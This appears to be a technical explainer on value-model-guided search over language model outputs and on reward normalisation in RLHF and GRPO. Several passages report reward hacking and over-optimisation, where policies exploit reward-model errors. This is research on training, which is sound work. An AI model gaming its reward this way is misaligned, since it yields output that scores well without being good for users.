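# Using a learned value model in place of an unknown reward when searching over language model outputs

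## What is planning over a language model's outputs, and why can the reward be missing?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a decoding program picks one. This repeats until the program picks a special end token. In planning, or decoding-time search, the program tries several possible continuations, scores them, and commits to the one that scores best before continuing. This changes the choice of output but not the model's weights.

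The result of the search then depends on the score. Many language models have been trained with reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more probable when they earn a high number, called the reward. The reward is the obvious score to use, but often nobody can compute it once the model is in use. It may depend on an answer nobody has yet, or on a scoring network that its developer never published. Some training methods also produce a value model, a second network that predicts future reward from unfinished text. A search can use these predictions in place of the reward.

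### Text generation as a decision process

Reinforcement learning describes a problem in terms of states, actions and rewards. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, apply this description to language models. The state is the prompt plus all the tokens so far, and an action is the next token. Transitions are deterministic because each action only appends its token to the state. The episode ends with the end token. Leblond, Alayrac and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Translation Decoding beyond Beam Search*, set up translation the same way, with the source sentence in place of the prompt.

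A step can be larger than a token. The agents in *KARL* (2026) write search queries, summaries and answers, and the planning search treats each of these as one step. The state after a query also depends on the results returned, but for plain text, the current text and the next step fully determine the next state. Unlike a robot, which needs a model of how the world will respond to its movements, a program planning over plain text can copy a half-written answer, try an ending, delete it and try another, using only computing time.

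In this description the language model is the policy, a rule that gives a probability to each action in each state. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first teach the policy to follow instructions, then collect human comparisons between responses, and then optimise the policy against a reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the usual reward model as a network that reads a prompt with a finished response and returns a single number. Developers train it on pairs of responses in which people marked the one they preferred. For mathematics and code, developers often use an automatic checker instead, which compares the final answer with a known one or runs tests. Either way, the policy normally receives a single number at the last token, called the terminal reward, r.

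Optimising r alone can push the policy toward odd text that happens to score well. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the model, usually from just before reinforcement learning began, and charge the policy for departing from it. The frozen copy is the reference policy. The charge is the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Don't throw away your value model!*, write the reward at step t of a response with T tokens as

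r_t = −β log( p(a_t | s_t) / p_ref(a_t | s_t) )  for t < T

r_T = −β log( p(a_T | s_T) / p_ref(a_T | s_T) ) + r

Here s_t is the state, a_t is the token chosen in that state, p is the policy's probability for that token, and p_ref is the reference policy's probability for it. The coefficient β sets the size of the penalty for departing from the reference policy.

Suppose β = 0.15 and a three-token response receives a terminal reward of 1. The policy gives the tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.5, and the reference policy gives them 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6. The penalty is 0.15 × log 2, or about 0.104, for the first token and zero for the second. The third token gets a bonus of about 0.027 because the policy gave it a lower probability than the reference policy did. (The penalty can be negative for a single token, but its average over tokens sampled from the policy cannot.) Adding the terminal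 reward to the last step gives step rewards of about −0.104, 0 and 1.027.

The sum of all rewards from a given step onward is the return:

G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + … + γ^(T−t) r_T

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. Lambert notes that RLHF implementations usually set it to 1, which means no discounting. With γ = 1, the return in the example is 0.923 from the first token and 1.027 from the second.

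A value model V takes a partial text and predicts the expected return if a given policy finishes it. The Q-value of an action is the same quantity with the next step already fixed, so with deterministic transitions it equals the reward for that step plus the discount factor γ times the value of the resulting state. Both depend on the policy, so the same half-finished proof can have a high value under a strong model and a low one under a weak model. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, with no KL penalty and no discounting, the ideal value of a partial solution is the probability that it will end in a correct answer. This setup is common, and Li, Li and colleagues (2026) use it for training in *Unlocking the Critic*.

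Lambert also describes a simpler view, common in RLHF, that treats the whole response as one action with no intermediate states. This view is enough for many training algorithms but not for planning, which requires choices partway through the response.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm behind much of early RLHF, trains the policy and the value model (also called the critic) together. In *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) count two other networks in a standard PPO pipeline, the reward model and the reference policy, which stay fixed during training. In each round, the policy generates a batch of responses, the reward model and the reference policy supply the step rewards, and the program adds these up into returns. Training then adjusts the critic to reduce the squared error between its predictions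 and the returns. It also adjusts the policy to make a token more likely where the return was above the prediction and less likely where it was below, and PPO clips the change to keep each update from going too far. After training, generating text requires only the policy. Liu and colleagues observed in 2023 that trainers usually either did not save the value model or did not release it.

Since then, many developers have stopped training a value model. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) describes a shift toward methods such as group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each response's reward with the group's average. Besta and colleagues attribute this shift largely to memory, since the value model, or critic, is another large network to hold and train. A recent language model may therefore lack both a reward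 and a value model, and someone would have to train the value model before a search could use it.

### One sentence through several decoders

Liu and colleagues give an example in which the task is to continue the prompt "You can't fix one dangerous situation with one ..." in a positive tone. The policy still gives "bad" the highest probability as the next token, even though it had already been trained with PPO for positive sentiment.

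Greedy decoding and sampling both choose each token without evaluating the text that could follow it. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it writes "bad", the continuation turns negative, and the task fails. Sampling draws each token at random in proportion to its probability, so it usually writes "bad" too.

Beam search keeps k partial texts at once. As Leblond and colleagues describe it, the program extends each one by its k most probable next tokens, then keeps the k most probable results. But it still ranks them by the model's own probability, which favoured "bad" earlier, and the most probable output can be a poor one. Leblond and colleagues cite a finding by Stahlberg and Byrne that, for more than half of the sentences in a translation test, the most probable output was the empty sentence.

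Best-of-n samples n complete continuations, scores each one with an outside scorer, and keeps the best. Lambert reports that the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which spend extra computing time on a query, often use related techniques. The weakness of best-of-n is that every sample starts from scratch. Suppose the policy begins its output with "bad" nine times in ten. With n = 4, all four samples begin with "bad" about two times in three, and then no scorer can find a continuation that begins differently.

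With look-ahead, the program instead opens a branch for "bad" and a branch for "person", extends both by a few tokens, and scores the unfinished texts. It uses the scores to choose one token, then repeats the procedure for the next. Liu and colleagues did this with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which builds a tree of continuations through repeated simulation. After the search, "person" ranked above "bad", and the sentence ended positively. The Go programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero had earlier used the same combination of a value network and MCTS. *KARL* uses a much lighter version. At each step the agent proposes two candidates, a small value model scores both, and the program keeps the one with the higher score. The program repeats the whole run several times and combines the results.

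Best-of-n only has to score finished texts, which is what a reward model does. Look-ahead has to score text that stops mid-sentence, which is usually outside a reward model's training data but within a value model's. Some branches reach the end token during the search, and the natural score for them is the terminal reward r. If nobody can compute r then, the remaining candidate is the terminal value, which is the value model's output on a complete text.

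### Why the reward can be missing

The most basic reason a reward can be missing is that many rewards require a reference answer. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a study of errors in automatic reward signals, finds that this is true of rule-based answer checkers, language models that compare a response with a reference, and process reward models, which score the intermediate steps of a solution. Developers have the reference answer during training, but a user with a new problem does not. Leblond and colleagues call such measures "privileged". BLEU, the standard score in machine translation, counts overlaps with a human translation, so it is undefined for a sentence that nobody has translated.

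Liu and colleagues had the same problem in a question-answering task. Their policy wrote a statement of background knowledge to help a second model answer a question, and computing the reward required the true answer. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) studies a setting with many sampled answers to every question but correctness labels for only 1% of the test set. When the reward is a person's judgement, the difficulty is mainly speed. People could rate a handful of finished drafts, but a tree search may need dozens of ratings to choose a single token.

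Researchers also withhold a reward on purpose. In the sentiment experiments of Liu and colleagues, the reward came from a public classifier that they could have run during decoding. They left it out of the search because a high score from that classifier was the final objective. This is a sensible precaution, but it means that some of the published evidence on missing rewards comes from cases where the reward was available.

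The reward can also be missing because developers keep their reward models private. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) argued that developers should share more about their reward models through open or partly open releases. Some recipes now use public ones. *Rufus-Air* (2026), for example, used Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which anyone can run to score new text. But the recipe also subtracted a penalty proportional to length, so reproducing the full training reward requires knowing the size of that penalty too.

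A reward can be available but too slow to compute for every candidate. Running hidden tests on a program, or checking a proof, may take far longer than a pass through a scoring network. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci, 2026) studies a search in which every candidate gets a quick learned score, but each call to the verifier uses far more resources. If the searcher knew how scores related to success, the best rule would be to verify a candidate only when its chance of passing exceeds a break-even threshold. The paper's algorithm works without that knowledge. Compared with the smallest fixed budget that solved every solvable problem, it cut average resource use by a factor of 2.9 on competition mathematics and 5.5 on competitive programming. Limited access to a reward is a milder problem than having none, since the search can still confirm its answer at the end.

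In the last case, the reward model is available but the constants used to normalise its output are lost. Some PPO implementations replace the terminal reward r with (r − μ0)/σ0, where μ0 and σ0 are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for a set of responses that the initial policy wrote before training. The value model learns to predict returns on this normalised scale. Without the two constants, a user can still compute r but cannot convert it to the units of V, so a tree that mixes the two compares numbers on different scales. Liu and colleagues recommend using the terminal value here too.

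A search may have the terminal reward r but not the per-token KL penalties, or the reverse. Computing the penalties requires the reference policy and the value of β, and some implementations adjust β throughout training without recording its final value.

### Two gaps behind one phrase

"Unknown reward" can mean that a training reward exists but the search cannot compute it, or that nobody has written down what people want from the text. A value model helps with the first problem but not the second.

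The value model differs from the training reward partly because of ordinary prediction error and partly because it learned to predict a different quantity. Its targets were returns from unfinished states, including KL penalties, and Liu and colleagues point out that PPO never trains its output on a complete text to match r. They still consider the approximation reasonable, partly because many implementations start the value model from the reward model's weights. Li and colleagues show that the difference can matter. They froze a critic and compared its scores on responses to the same problem with the same outcome, right or wrong. Longer responses scored lower, with a correlation of −0.43, although the true reward was identical. When they trained a policy on the raw scores, it stopped reasoning and gave short answers. This is over-optimisation, which means raising a learned score by exploiting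 its errors, and it can happen in search as well as in training.

Even before a value model is added, the training reward differs from what people want. Lambert calls the reward signal in RLHF "at best a proxy objective". *Checking the Checkers* distinguishes the reward a designer intends from the reward the checker gives. If the designer cares about valid reasoning, passing a right answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive. Random checker errors multiply the average difference in reward between right and wrong answers by 1 minus the rate at which the checker passes wrong answers, minus the rate at which it fails right ones. A checker that passes 10% of wrong answers and fails 20% of right ones keeps 70% of that difference.

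Even a perfect value model would reproduce every fault in the reward it was trained to predict, and a more thorough search would find text that exploits those faults more fully. Judging whether the text improved therefore requires human readers or a verifier that people have good reason to trust, because scoring the outputs with the original reward model shows only whether the value model was a good substitute for it.

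## How is the scale of the reward set and normalised in RLHF?

A value model's predictions are in the units of its training reward, so you need to know how the trainers set those units to interpret them. If a checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the scale is clear. If the reward comes from a network trained on human comparisons, the data determine only part of the scale and the trainers choose the rest.

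### What comparisons determine

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two rewards into the probability that a person prefers one response to the other:

P(y_c preferred to y_r) = sigmoid( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) ),  where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, y_c is the response the labeller chose, and y_r is the one they rejected. Training minimises the average negative log of this probability over the dataset. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) used this loss to reproduce OpenAI's 2020 work on summarising Reddit posts.

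Now add a constant c(x) to the reward of every response to prompt x:

[r(x, y_c) + c(x)] − [r(x, y_r) + c(x)] = r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)

When a reward model is trained on comparisons between two responses to the same prompt, adding a constant c to both rewards leaves the loss unchanged because c cancels. The zero point is therefore arbitrary and can differ from prompt to prompt, so a reward of 3 on one prompt and 1 on another does not establish that the first response is better. The same holds for choices among more than two responses. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) had people pick the best of four responses, and modelled the probability of each pick as e^r for that response divided by the sum of e^r over all four. Adding c to all four rewards multiplies the numerator and denominator by e^c, which leaves the probability unchanged.

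Multiplying the rewards by a constant changes the loss because it changes the gaps between them. A gap of 1 between two responses corresponds to a 73% preference for the higher-scoring one, a gap of 2 to 88%, and a gap of 3 to 95%. If people prefer one kind of response with probability p, the loss is lowest when the gap equals log(p/(1 − p)), which is 0.41 for p = 0.6 and 2.94 for p = 0.95. The rewards are therefore less spread out when comparisons are hard or noisy than when they are decisive. With perfectly consistent labels, a wider gap would always lower the loss, and the spread would depend on when training stopped, but real labels are noisy. On the four-way comparisons, Ziegler and his co-authors agreed with one another about 60% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. They agreed with their hired labellers 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries.

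Huang and colleagues trained four reward models at each size, with different random seeds, and measured the rewards on held-out comparisons. The seed could move the zero point by more than the spread of rewards within a model, but it hardly changed the spread itself. At 2.8 billion parameters, the average reward was 0.93, with a standard deviation of 2.39 across seeds, and the spread was 1.36, with a standard deviation of 0.21. At 6.9 billion parameters, the average was 4.78 ± 1.55 and the spread was 1.91 ± 0.08.

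The loss also covers only the score at the end token, although a reward model produces a score at every token. In an example that Huang and colleagues print, the end token scored 0.65 and most of the earlier tokens scored between −7 and −2. Constants measured on finished responses give no information about the scores at earlier tokens.

The reward's arbitrary zero point matters because training code often combines the reward with fixed numbers. It would be harmless if the program only ranked finished answers to one prompt. A common rule, which Huang and colleagues also adopted, gives a response without an end token a reward of −1. This is a harsh penalty on a scale with mean 4.8 and standard deviation 1.9, where it is about three standard deviations below average, but it is only one standard deviation below average on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The same problem arises with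 the KL penalty and in a search that mixes rewards with values.

RLHF practitioners have set the reward scale in many ways. In the table, r is the reward model's raw output, and "recoverable" means that someone with only the transformed number can calculate r.

| Method | Quantity transformed | Sample behind the constants | Fixed or moving | Is r recoverable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, variance 1 | Terminal reward | Responses from the initial model | Fixed for each reward model | Yes, with μ0 and σ0 |
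| Centring on references | Terminal reward | Human-written reference texts | Fixed | Yes, with one mean |
| Calibration z-score | Terminal reward | A chosen dataset, such as the preference data | Fixed | Yes, with mean and standard deviation |
| Location-aware z-score | Reward of each text segment | The same kind of dataset, sorted by position | Fixed functions | Yes, with four coefficients and the position |
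| Running z-score with clipping | Terminal reward | Rewards seen so far in training | Moving | Only inside the clipping range, with that step's constants |
| Running min–max | Terminal reward | Lowest and highest reward so far | Moving | Yes, with that step's two extremes |
| Reward whitening | Every step reward, KL penalties included | Current minibatch | Moving | Only if the program logged the minibatch statistics |
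| Sigmoid of centred reward | Terminal reward | Reference responses to the same prompt | Fixed once sampled | In principle, but badly near 0 and 1 |
| Group standardisation | Advantage of each response | All sampled responses to the same prompt | Moving | Only with the group's mean and standard deviation |

### Constants measured once

Ziegler and colleagues used the mean and standard deviation of the initial model's rewards, the μ0 and σ0 introduced earlier:

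r̃ = (r − μ0) / σ0

If μ0 = 4.8 and σ0 = 1.9, a raw reward of 6.7 becomes 1.0, which is one standard deviation above the initial model's mean reward. Anyone with the two constants can recover the raw reward with r = σ0 r̃ + μ0.

The stated purpose of the normalisation was to keep the reward's scale consistent across training. In some runs, human labels were still being collected as the policy improved, and the reward model was retrained 19 times after its first training, each time with a fresh random output layer. The reward's zero point moves so far between seeds that, without normalisation, the reward would have jumped at every retraining. Such a run therefore has a different μ0 and σ0 for each reward model, and only the last pair matches the reward that the final policy and value model were last trained on.

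A year later, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI instead shifted the reward model's outputs so that the human-written reference summaries in their dataset had a mean score of 0. Huang and colleagues did this by scoring all the reference summaries, taking the mean, and building it into the reward model's output layer as a bias. The method does not divide the scores by anything, so a difference of 1 still corresponds to a 73% preference, to the extent that the reward model is calibrated. In their tests, accuracy rose with the size of the gap but did not follow the Bradley–Terry curve closely. The bias is also saved with the model's weights, whereas a separate μ0 and σ0 can be left in a training script and lost.

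Shifting all rewards by the same constant cannot remove an offset that differs from prompt to prompt. For example, Huang and colleagues print two reference summaries that scored −1.66 and 1.34. We cannot tell from these scores alone whether the second summary was better for its post than the first was for its own, or whether the model scores every summary of the second post higher.

A third option is to take the mean and standard deviation from a calibration dataset, often the preference data that trained the reward model. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the usual practice for keeping PPO stable. The formula is the same as above, but zero now corresponds to the mean reward of the calibration data. If the responses in that data score higher on average than those of the initial policy, training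 starts with a negative average reward. Reproducing the scale therefore requires knowing which data the mean and standard deviation came from, not only that the reward was normalised.

### Constants that move during training

Rewards drift upwards as the policy improves, so normalisation constants computed at the start of training become outdated. Many programs keep running statistics instead. Zheng, Dou and colleagues compared several such methods in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023), using a 7-billion-parameter Chinese model and prompts from a set of 8,000 on harmlessness and 20,000 on helpfulness.

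Reward scaling divides each reward by the standard deviation of a rolling discounted sum of past rewards, without subtracting a mean. Earlier work had found that it helped PPO on non-language tasks. Here it made no visible difference to the training curves.

Reward normalisation with clipping subtracts the mean, divides by the standard deviation, and then cuts off the result at a threshold δ:

r̃ = clip( (r − mean) / std, −δ, δ )

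Normalising the rewards and then clipping them to between −δ and δ made training more stable than plain PPO. One setting was δ = 0.3. If the normalised rewards were normally distributed, 76% of them would lie outside that range, so for most responses the policy would learn only whether the reward was above or below average. But the KL divergence from the starting model and the other warning signs kept rising, which Zheng and colleagues took as evidence that the policy would still collapse into repetitive, reward-seeking patterns in a longer run. Looser thresholds let the policy change more and reach higher rewards later on, but the higher rewards did not mean better answers in human evaluation.

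They tried the same treatment on advantages. A token's advantage is the estimated gap between the return and the value model's prediction, and PPO uses it to update the policy. Clipping the advantages hard had a similar steadying effect, but the threshold was harder to choose, and they recommended applying the treatment to the reward instead. The choice matters to someone who later wants to search with the value model, because normalising the reward changes the targets that the value model learns, while normalising the advantages affects only the policy's update.

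PPO-max normalises and clips rewards using a historical mean and variance, then adds a KL penalty. Training ran stably for 10,000 steps. People preferred the resulting English model to the supervised model it started from by 62% to 5% on harmlessness prompts and by 44% to 30% on helpfulness prompts. But PPO-max combines half a dozen changes. The comparisons of individual changes used a subset of the Chinese data, stopped before the models reached their best results, and relied mainly on training curves, so they are decent evidence about stability but weak evidence about quality.

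### Rewards paid at every step

Adding a constant c to the terminal reward changes every response's total reward by c. If c is instead added to the reward at every step, the total for a response with T steps changes by cT, which favours longer responses when c is positive and shorter ones when c is negative.

This matters for whitening, an optional step in OpenAI's 2019 code that Huang and colleagues reimplemented. It takes all the step rewards in a minibatch, terminal rewards and KL penalties alike. With m for their mean and s for their standard deviation, it replaces each step reward v with

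v′ = (v − m)/s + m

The code adds m back so that the average step reward stays the same. This equals v/s + m(1 − 1/s), so every token receives the same constant in addition to its rescaled reward. In a batch of 50-token summaries, each with a terminal reward of 4.5 and negligible KL penalties, m = 0.09 and s = 0.63. The last token's reward becomes about 7.09, and every other token's becomes about −0.053. A summary ten tokens longer than the rest is therefore penalised as much as if its original reward had dropped by about a third of a point.

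Huang and colleagues trained models with and without whitening at 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and had GPT-3.5 compare their summaries with human-written ones. The models trained with whitening produced shorter summaries and won less often. Among summaries of similar length, the two versions did about equally well. The per-token penalty is a plausible cause of the shorter outputs, since rewards are mostly positive once the policy beats the references. The experiment establishes only that whitening changed the length and that the judge preferred longer summaries. Whitening also makes it hard to tell what units the value model's outputs are in, because m and s change with every minibatch.

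The problem arose in a different form in later work by Yin and colleagues, who trained a reward model that scores segments of text, each usually a phrase. A new segment begins wherever the language model's uncertainty about the next token exceeds a threshold. The reward model learns from ordinary comparisons of whole responses, scoring each response by the average of its segment rewards. PPO then maximises the sum of the segment rewards.

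The mean and standard deviation of whole-response rewards do not suit the segments, because a segment's typical reward can depend on where in the response it falls. Yin and colleagues therefore gave each segment a position p, its index divided by the number of segments, and measured the mean and standard deviation of the rewards at each position in a calibration set. They then fitted two lines:

Mean(p) = w_μ log p + b_μ,  Std(p) = w_σ log p + b_σ

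At the end of the response, p = 1 and log p = 0, so the two intercepts serve as the old constants. Suppose the fit gives Mean(p) = 1 + 0.5 log p and Std(p) = 1 + 0.2 log p. A segment a quarter of the way through then has an expected reward of 0.31, and a segment with that reward normalises to 0. Normalising it with the constants from the end of the response would give −0.69 instead. Every ordinary early segment would then lower the policy's total reward, so the policy could raise its total by writing fewer of them.

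The full method, which also spreads each segment's reward evenly over its tokens, performed well against whole-response and token-level rewards on three chat benchmarks. It is awkward to use for decoding because the position p depends on the final number of segments. That number is available in PPO, which scores complete samples, but not in a search that is halfway through a response.

### Bounded rewards

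Every formula so far, apart from clipping, is a straight line, so a response that fools the reward model into an extreme score keeps its extreme score. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, argue that the reward should have an upper limit, and that it should rise quickly at first and then level off. They propose Preference as Reward (PAR):

r_PAR = sigmoid( r − r_ref )

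where r_ref is the reward of a response to the same prompt from the reference policy. By the Bradley–Terry formula, this is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer the new response to the reference. The default averages it over ten reference responses, though one proved nearly as good. Because r and r_ref share a prompt, the offset c(x) cancels, which none of the methods with one constant for all prompts can achieve.

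The main test used PPO to train Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, for one epoch on about 33,000 examples. DeepSeek-V3 then compared the trained model's responses with those of the supervised starting model on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, with a correction for length. A score of 50% means no change from the starting model.

| Reward used in PPO | Win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model (no PPO) | 50.0% | 899 |
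| Raw reward | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Running z-score | 0.03% | 3,183 |
| Clipped to one running standard deviation either side of the mean | 0.0% | 3,096 |
| Log-sigmoid of centred reward | 47.6% | 1,556 |
| Running min–max | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 |

The log-sigmoid variant subtracts a high reference reward, the 85th percentile of a normal curve fitted to the reference responses, and takes the logarithm of the sigmoid of the difference. The result has an upper limit of 0 but no lower limit. The running z-score did no better than the raw reward. Clipping failed completely even though it limits the reward, likely because its upper limit is one standard deviation above the running mean and therefore rises as the policy learns to exploit the reward. The limits of min–max scaling also move, but each new extreme widens the range and shrinks the differences between the other scaled rewards.

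The KL penalty probably accounts for much of the difference between these results and the stable runs of Zheng and colleagues, who also used a running z-score with clipping. Fu and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.005, a tenth of the 0.05 in the KL experiments of Zheng and colleagues, who considered the penalty critical. The penalty also complicates the comparison between methods, because a fixed KL coefficient weighs more heavily against a reward capped at 1 than against a raw reward that keeps climbing. Fu and colleagues found that raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 on the raw reward also improved the win rate, so some of PAR's lead may come from a stronger effective penalty and not from the shape of the curve.

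The PAR paper also proves that bounded rewards bound the variance of the return, which should make the value model easier to train. If every step reward stays below 1 in size, the variance is at most 1/(1 − γ)². With the paper's discount factor of 0.999, this limit is one million, so it explains little about the runs. The training curves are better evidence that PAR helps, since the value model's loss was visibly steadier with it.

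On a second dataset of conversations, training on the raw reward made Gemma2-9B collapse after about 2,600 steps and Llama3.1-8B collapse between about 2,600 and 4,200 steps. Both stayed stable with PAR. Qwen3-4B-Base trained well with or without PAR. The benefit was also smaller under GRPO, which has no value model to destabilise. PAR did little to improve the best checkpoint of a run. It mainly kept the policy good for longer, so it mattered less when training stopped.

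When there is one reference, the raw reward can be recovered from the sigmoid output with r = r_ref + log( r_PAR / (1 − r_PAR) ). But raw rewards 6 and 7 points above the reference become 0.998 and 0.999, and that difference is smaller than a value model's ordinary prediction errors.

### Dividing by the spread of a group

GRPO, which compares several responses to the same prompt, normalises within each group. For G responses with rewards R_1 to R_G, the standard version computes

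A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / (std(R) + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Subtracting the mean removes any offset for the prompt, and dividing removes the unit. Apart from ε, any fixed μ0 and σ0 applied to the rewards beforehand would cancel out.

The subtraction is uncontroversial. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that it is equivalent to subtracting the average reward of the other responses and multiplying the result by (G − 1)/G. The division is disputed, and a 2025 variant called Dr. GRPO drops it.

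When rewards are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and k of the G answers are right, the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G. If one of eight answers is right, the standard deviation is 0.33, the right answer has an advantage of 2.65, and each wrong one has −0.38. If four are right, the advantages are 1 and −1. Bay and Yearick show that the size of a prompt's total update is proportional to the standard deviation if advantages are divided by it, and to its square if they are not. For one right answer in eight, the update is 66% as large as for an even split with the division and 44% as large without it. Even splits therefore get the most weight either way, but the division narrows the gap. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, concludes that the division gives the most weight to prompts that are almost decided and very little to evenly split ones,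 which is true of the single odd answer but not of the prompt as a whole.

Whether dividing by the group's standard deviation is a fault depends on what the trainer wants. With very large groups, training without the division raises the average success rate p, while training with it raises 2 arcsin √p, which gives more weight to progress on very easy and very hard problems. Bay and Yearick calculate that on Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with measured success rates, the division increases extreme prompts' share of the learning signal from 13.9% to 24.7%. In a simulation with 6,000 simplified prompts and no language model, the version with division improved on the hardest prompts, while the version without it stalled.

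Dividing by the standard deviation of a prompt's rewards makes updates noisier. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the error of a prompt's update that is inversely proportional to the variance of its rewards, so the bound is highest for prompts whose responses score almost alike. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) describes another error, which the division does not correct. Only groups with both right and wrong answers contribute to the update. If the true success rate is 5%, such a group of eight has an average success rate of about 15%, so the advantage of a correct answer is underestimated.

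For right-or-wrong rewards, whether to divide by the standard deviation has made little measurable difference in small runs. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics for 80 steps. Dr. GRPO, which omits the division, reached 52.9% and 54.4% accuracy with two seeds, against 52.6% for standard GRPO. On average, this difference is no larger than the one between the seeds. Dr. GRPO also changes how the loss accounts for length, so the difference may not come from the division.

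The case against dividing by the group's standard deviation is stronger when rewards are graded, because the size of a difference then carries information. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that when a prompt has two responses with different rewards, their advantages are always 1 and −1, however close the rewards are. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) give an example with three responses in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*. Rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 describe a large difference in quality and rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 a near tie, but after division both groups have advantages of about −1.22, 0 and 1.22.

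They compared this with subtracting the mean and multiplying by 6, which gives −3, 0 and 3 for the first group and −0.3, 0 and 0.3 for the second. The policy was a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, and the reward combined a rubric, an overall grade and automatic checks of explicit requirements. The two versions began alike, but the version that multiplied by 6 later improved faster, both in training reward and on a separate test of instruction following, and reached a higher peak. This was one diagnostic experiment, with a different grader from the main runs. Multiplying by 6 is the same as dividing every group by a standard deviation of one sixth, so the versions differed in average step size as well as in how they weighted the groups.

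Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, found a case where dividing by the group's standard deviation changes which probabilities the policy should report. They trained GLM-4.5-Air to forecast events and rewarded it with the negative of the Brier score, which is a squared error between the stated probabilities and the outcome. Without the division, honest probabilities earn the most reward in expectation. But all the forecasts in a group share one outcome, so the standard deviation depends on whether the event happens. With large groups, this pulls the policy toward a distorted probability proportional to q(k)/(σ_k + ε), where q(k) is the true probability of outcome k and σ_k is the standard deviation of the scores when k occurs.

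Suppose an event has a 70% chance and the forecasts cluster closely around 70%. The scores then vary 7/3 times as much when the event fails to happen as when it happens. Dividing the scores by this spread moves the target from 70% to about 84%, and the target rises further as the forecasts increase. In the experiments, the division worsened the probability scores but left the accuracy of the top choice largely unchanged, so a test of accuracy alone would have missed the damage.

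### Mixed rewards and current systems

Many systems in 2026 add several rewards together, so the scale of each reward determines its influence. *FLOORA* (2026) trained a model to design floor plans, using a learned reward model alongside checks of geometry and function that score between 0 and 1. Training a 0.6-billion-parameter model with the unscaled learned reward raised that reward to about 28.7, but geometric correctness ended at only 0.38. Moderately rescaling the learned reward kept it balanced with the checks.

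Group standardisation can undo such a weighting. *Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026), a report on an Alibaba system that plans tasks on mobile phones, works through the case of a reward of 1 for success minus a small charge λ × e for wasted effort. When every response in a group succeeds, only the charge varies:

A_i = −λ(e_i − mean(e)) / (λ std(e) + ε) ≈ −(e_i − mean(e)) / std(e)

The weight λ cancels, and saving a few steps counts about as much as success does in other groups. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) found the same cancellation with a small bonus for correct predictions, which produced advantages as large as 5 to 9.

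A method from Alibaba still divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, but sets a minimum for the denominator in groups that nearly always succeed. The minimum is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the success rate at which the effort penalty starts, so it is 0.3 when p = 0.9. If the penalty's weight λ is 0.1 and the effort scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, the advantages have a standard deviation of about 0.07, compared with 1 under the standard formula.

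These reports do not share a convention. Weng and colleagues design every reward component to lie between 0 and 1, subtract the group mean and multiply by a constant. Ye and colleagues only subtract the mean, and the Alibaba system uses a divisor with a minimum value. All three apply any centring or scaling to the advantages and leave the reward in its original units. A value model trained on such a reward would have a known scale, and recovering it would not require μ0 or σ0.

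## What do the normalisation constants do to the terminal reward?

Replacing a terminal reward r with (r − μ0)/σ0 keeps finished responses in the same order, but it changes how much the reward counts relative to the KL penalty in training and the value model's predictions in search.

### A change of reward scale is a change of β

With normalised rewards, RLHF looks for the policy p that maximises

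E[(r − μ0)/σ0] − β KL(p ‖ p_ref)

where E is the average over responses from p. Multiplying an objective by a positive constant does not move its maximum, so the same policy maximises σ0 times this expression:

E[r] − μ0 − σ0β KL(p ‖ p_ref)

The μ0 term is the same for every policy, so it drops out. This leaves the objective for the raw reward, with a KL coefficient of σ0β instead of β.

The formula for the best policy leads to the same result. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, give this policy in closed form: take each response's probability under the reference policy, multiply it by the exponential of its reward divided by the KL coefficient, and rescale the results to sum to 1. With the normalised reward, this becomes

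p*(y|x) ∝ p_ref(y|x) exp( (r(x, y) − μ0) / (σ0β) ) ∝ p_ref(y|x) exp( r(x, y) / (σ0β) )

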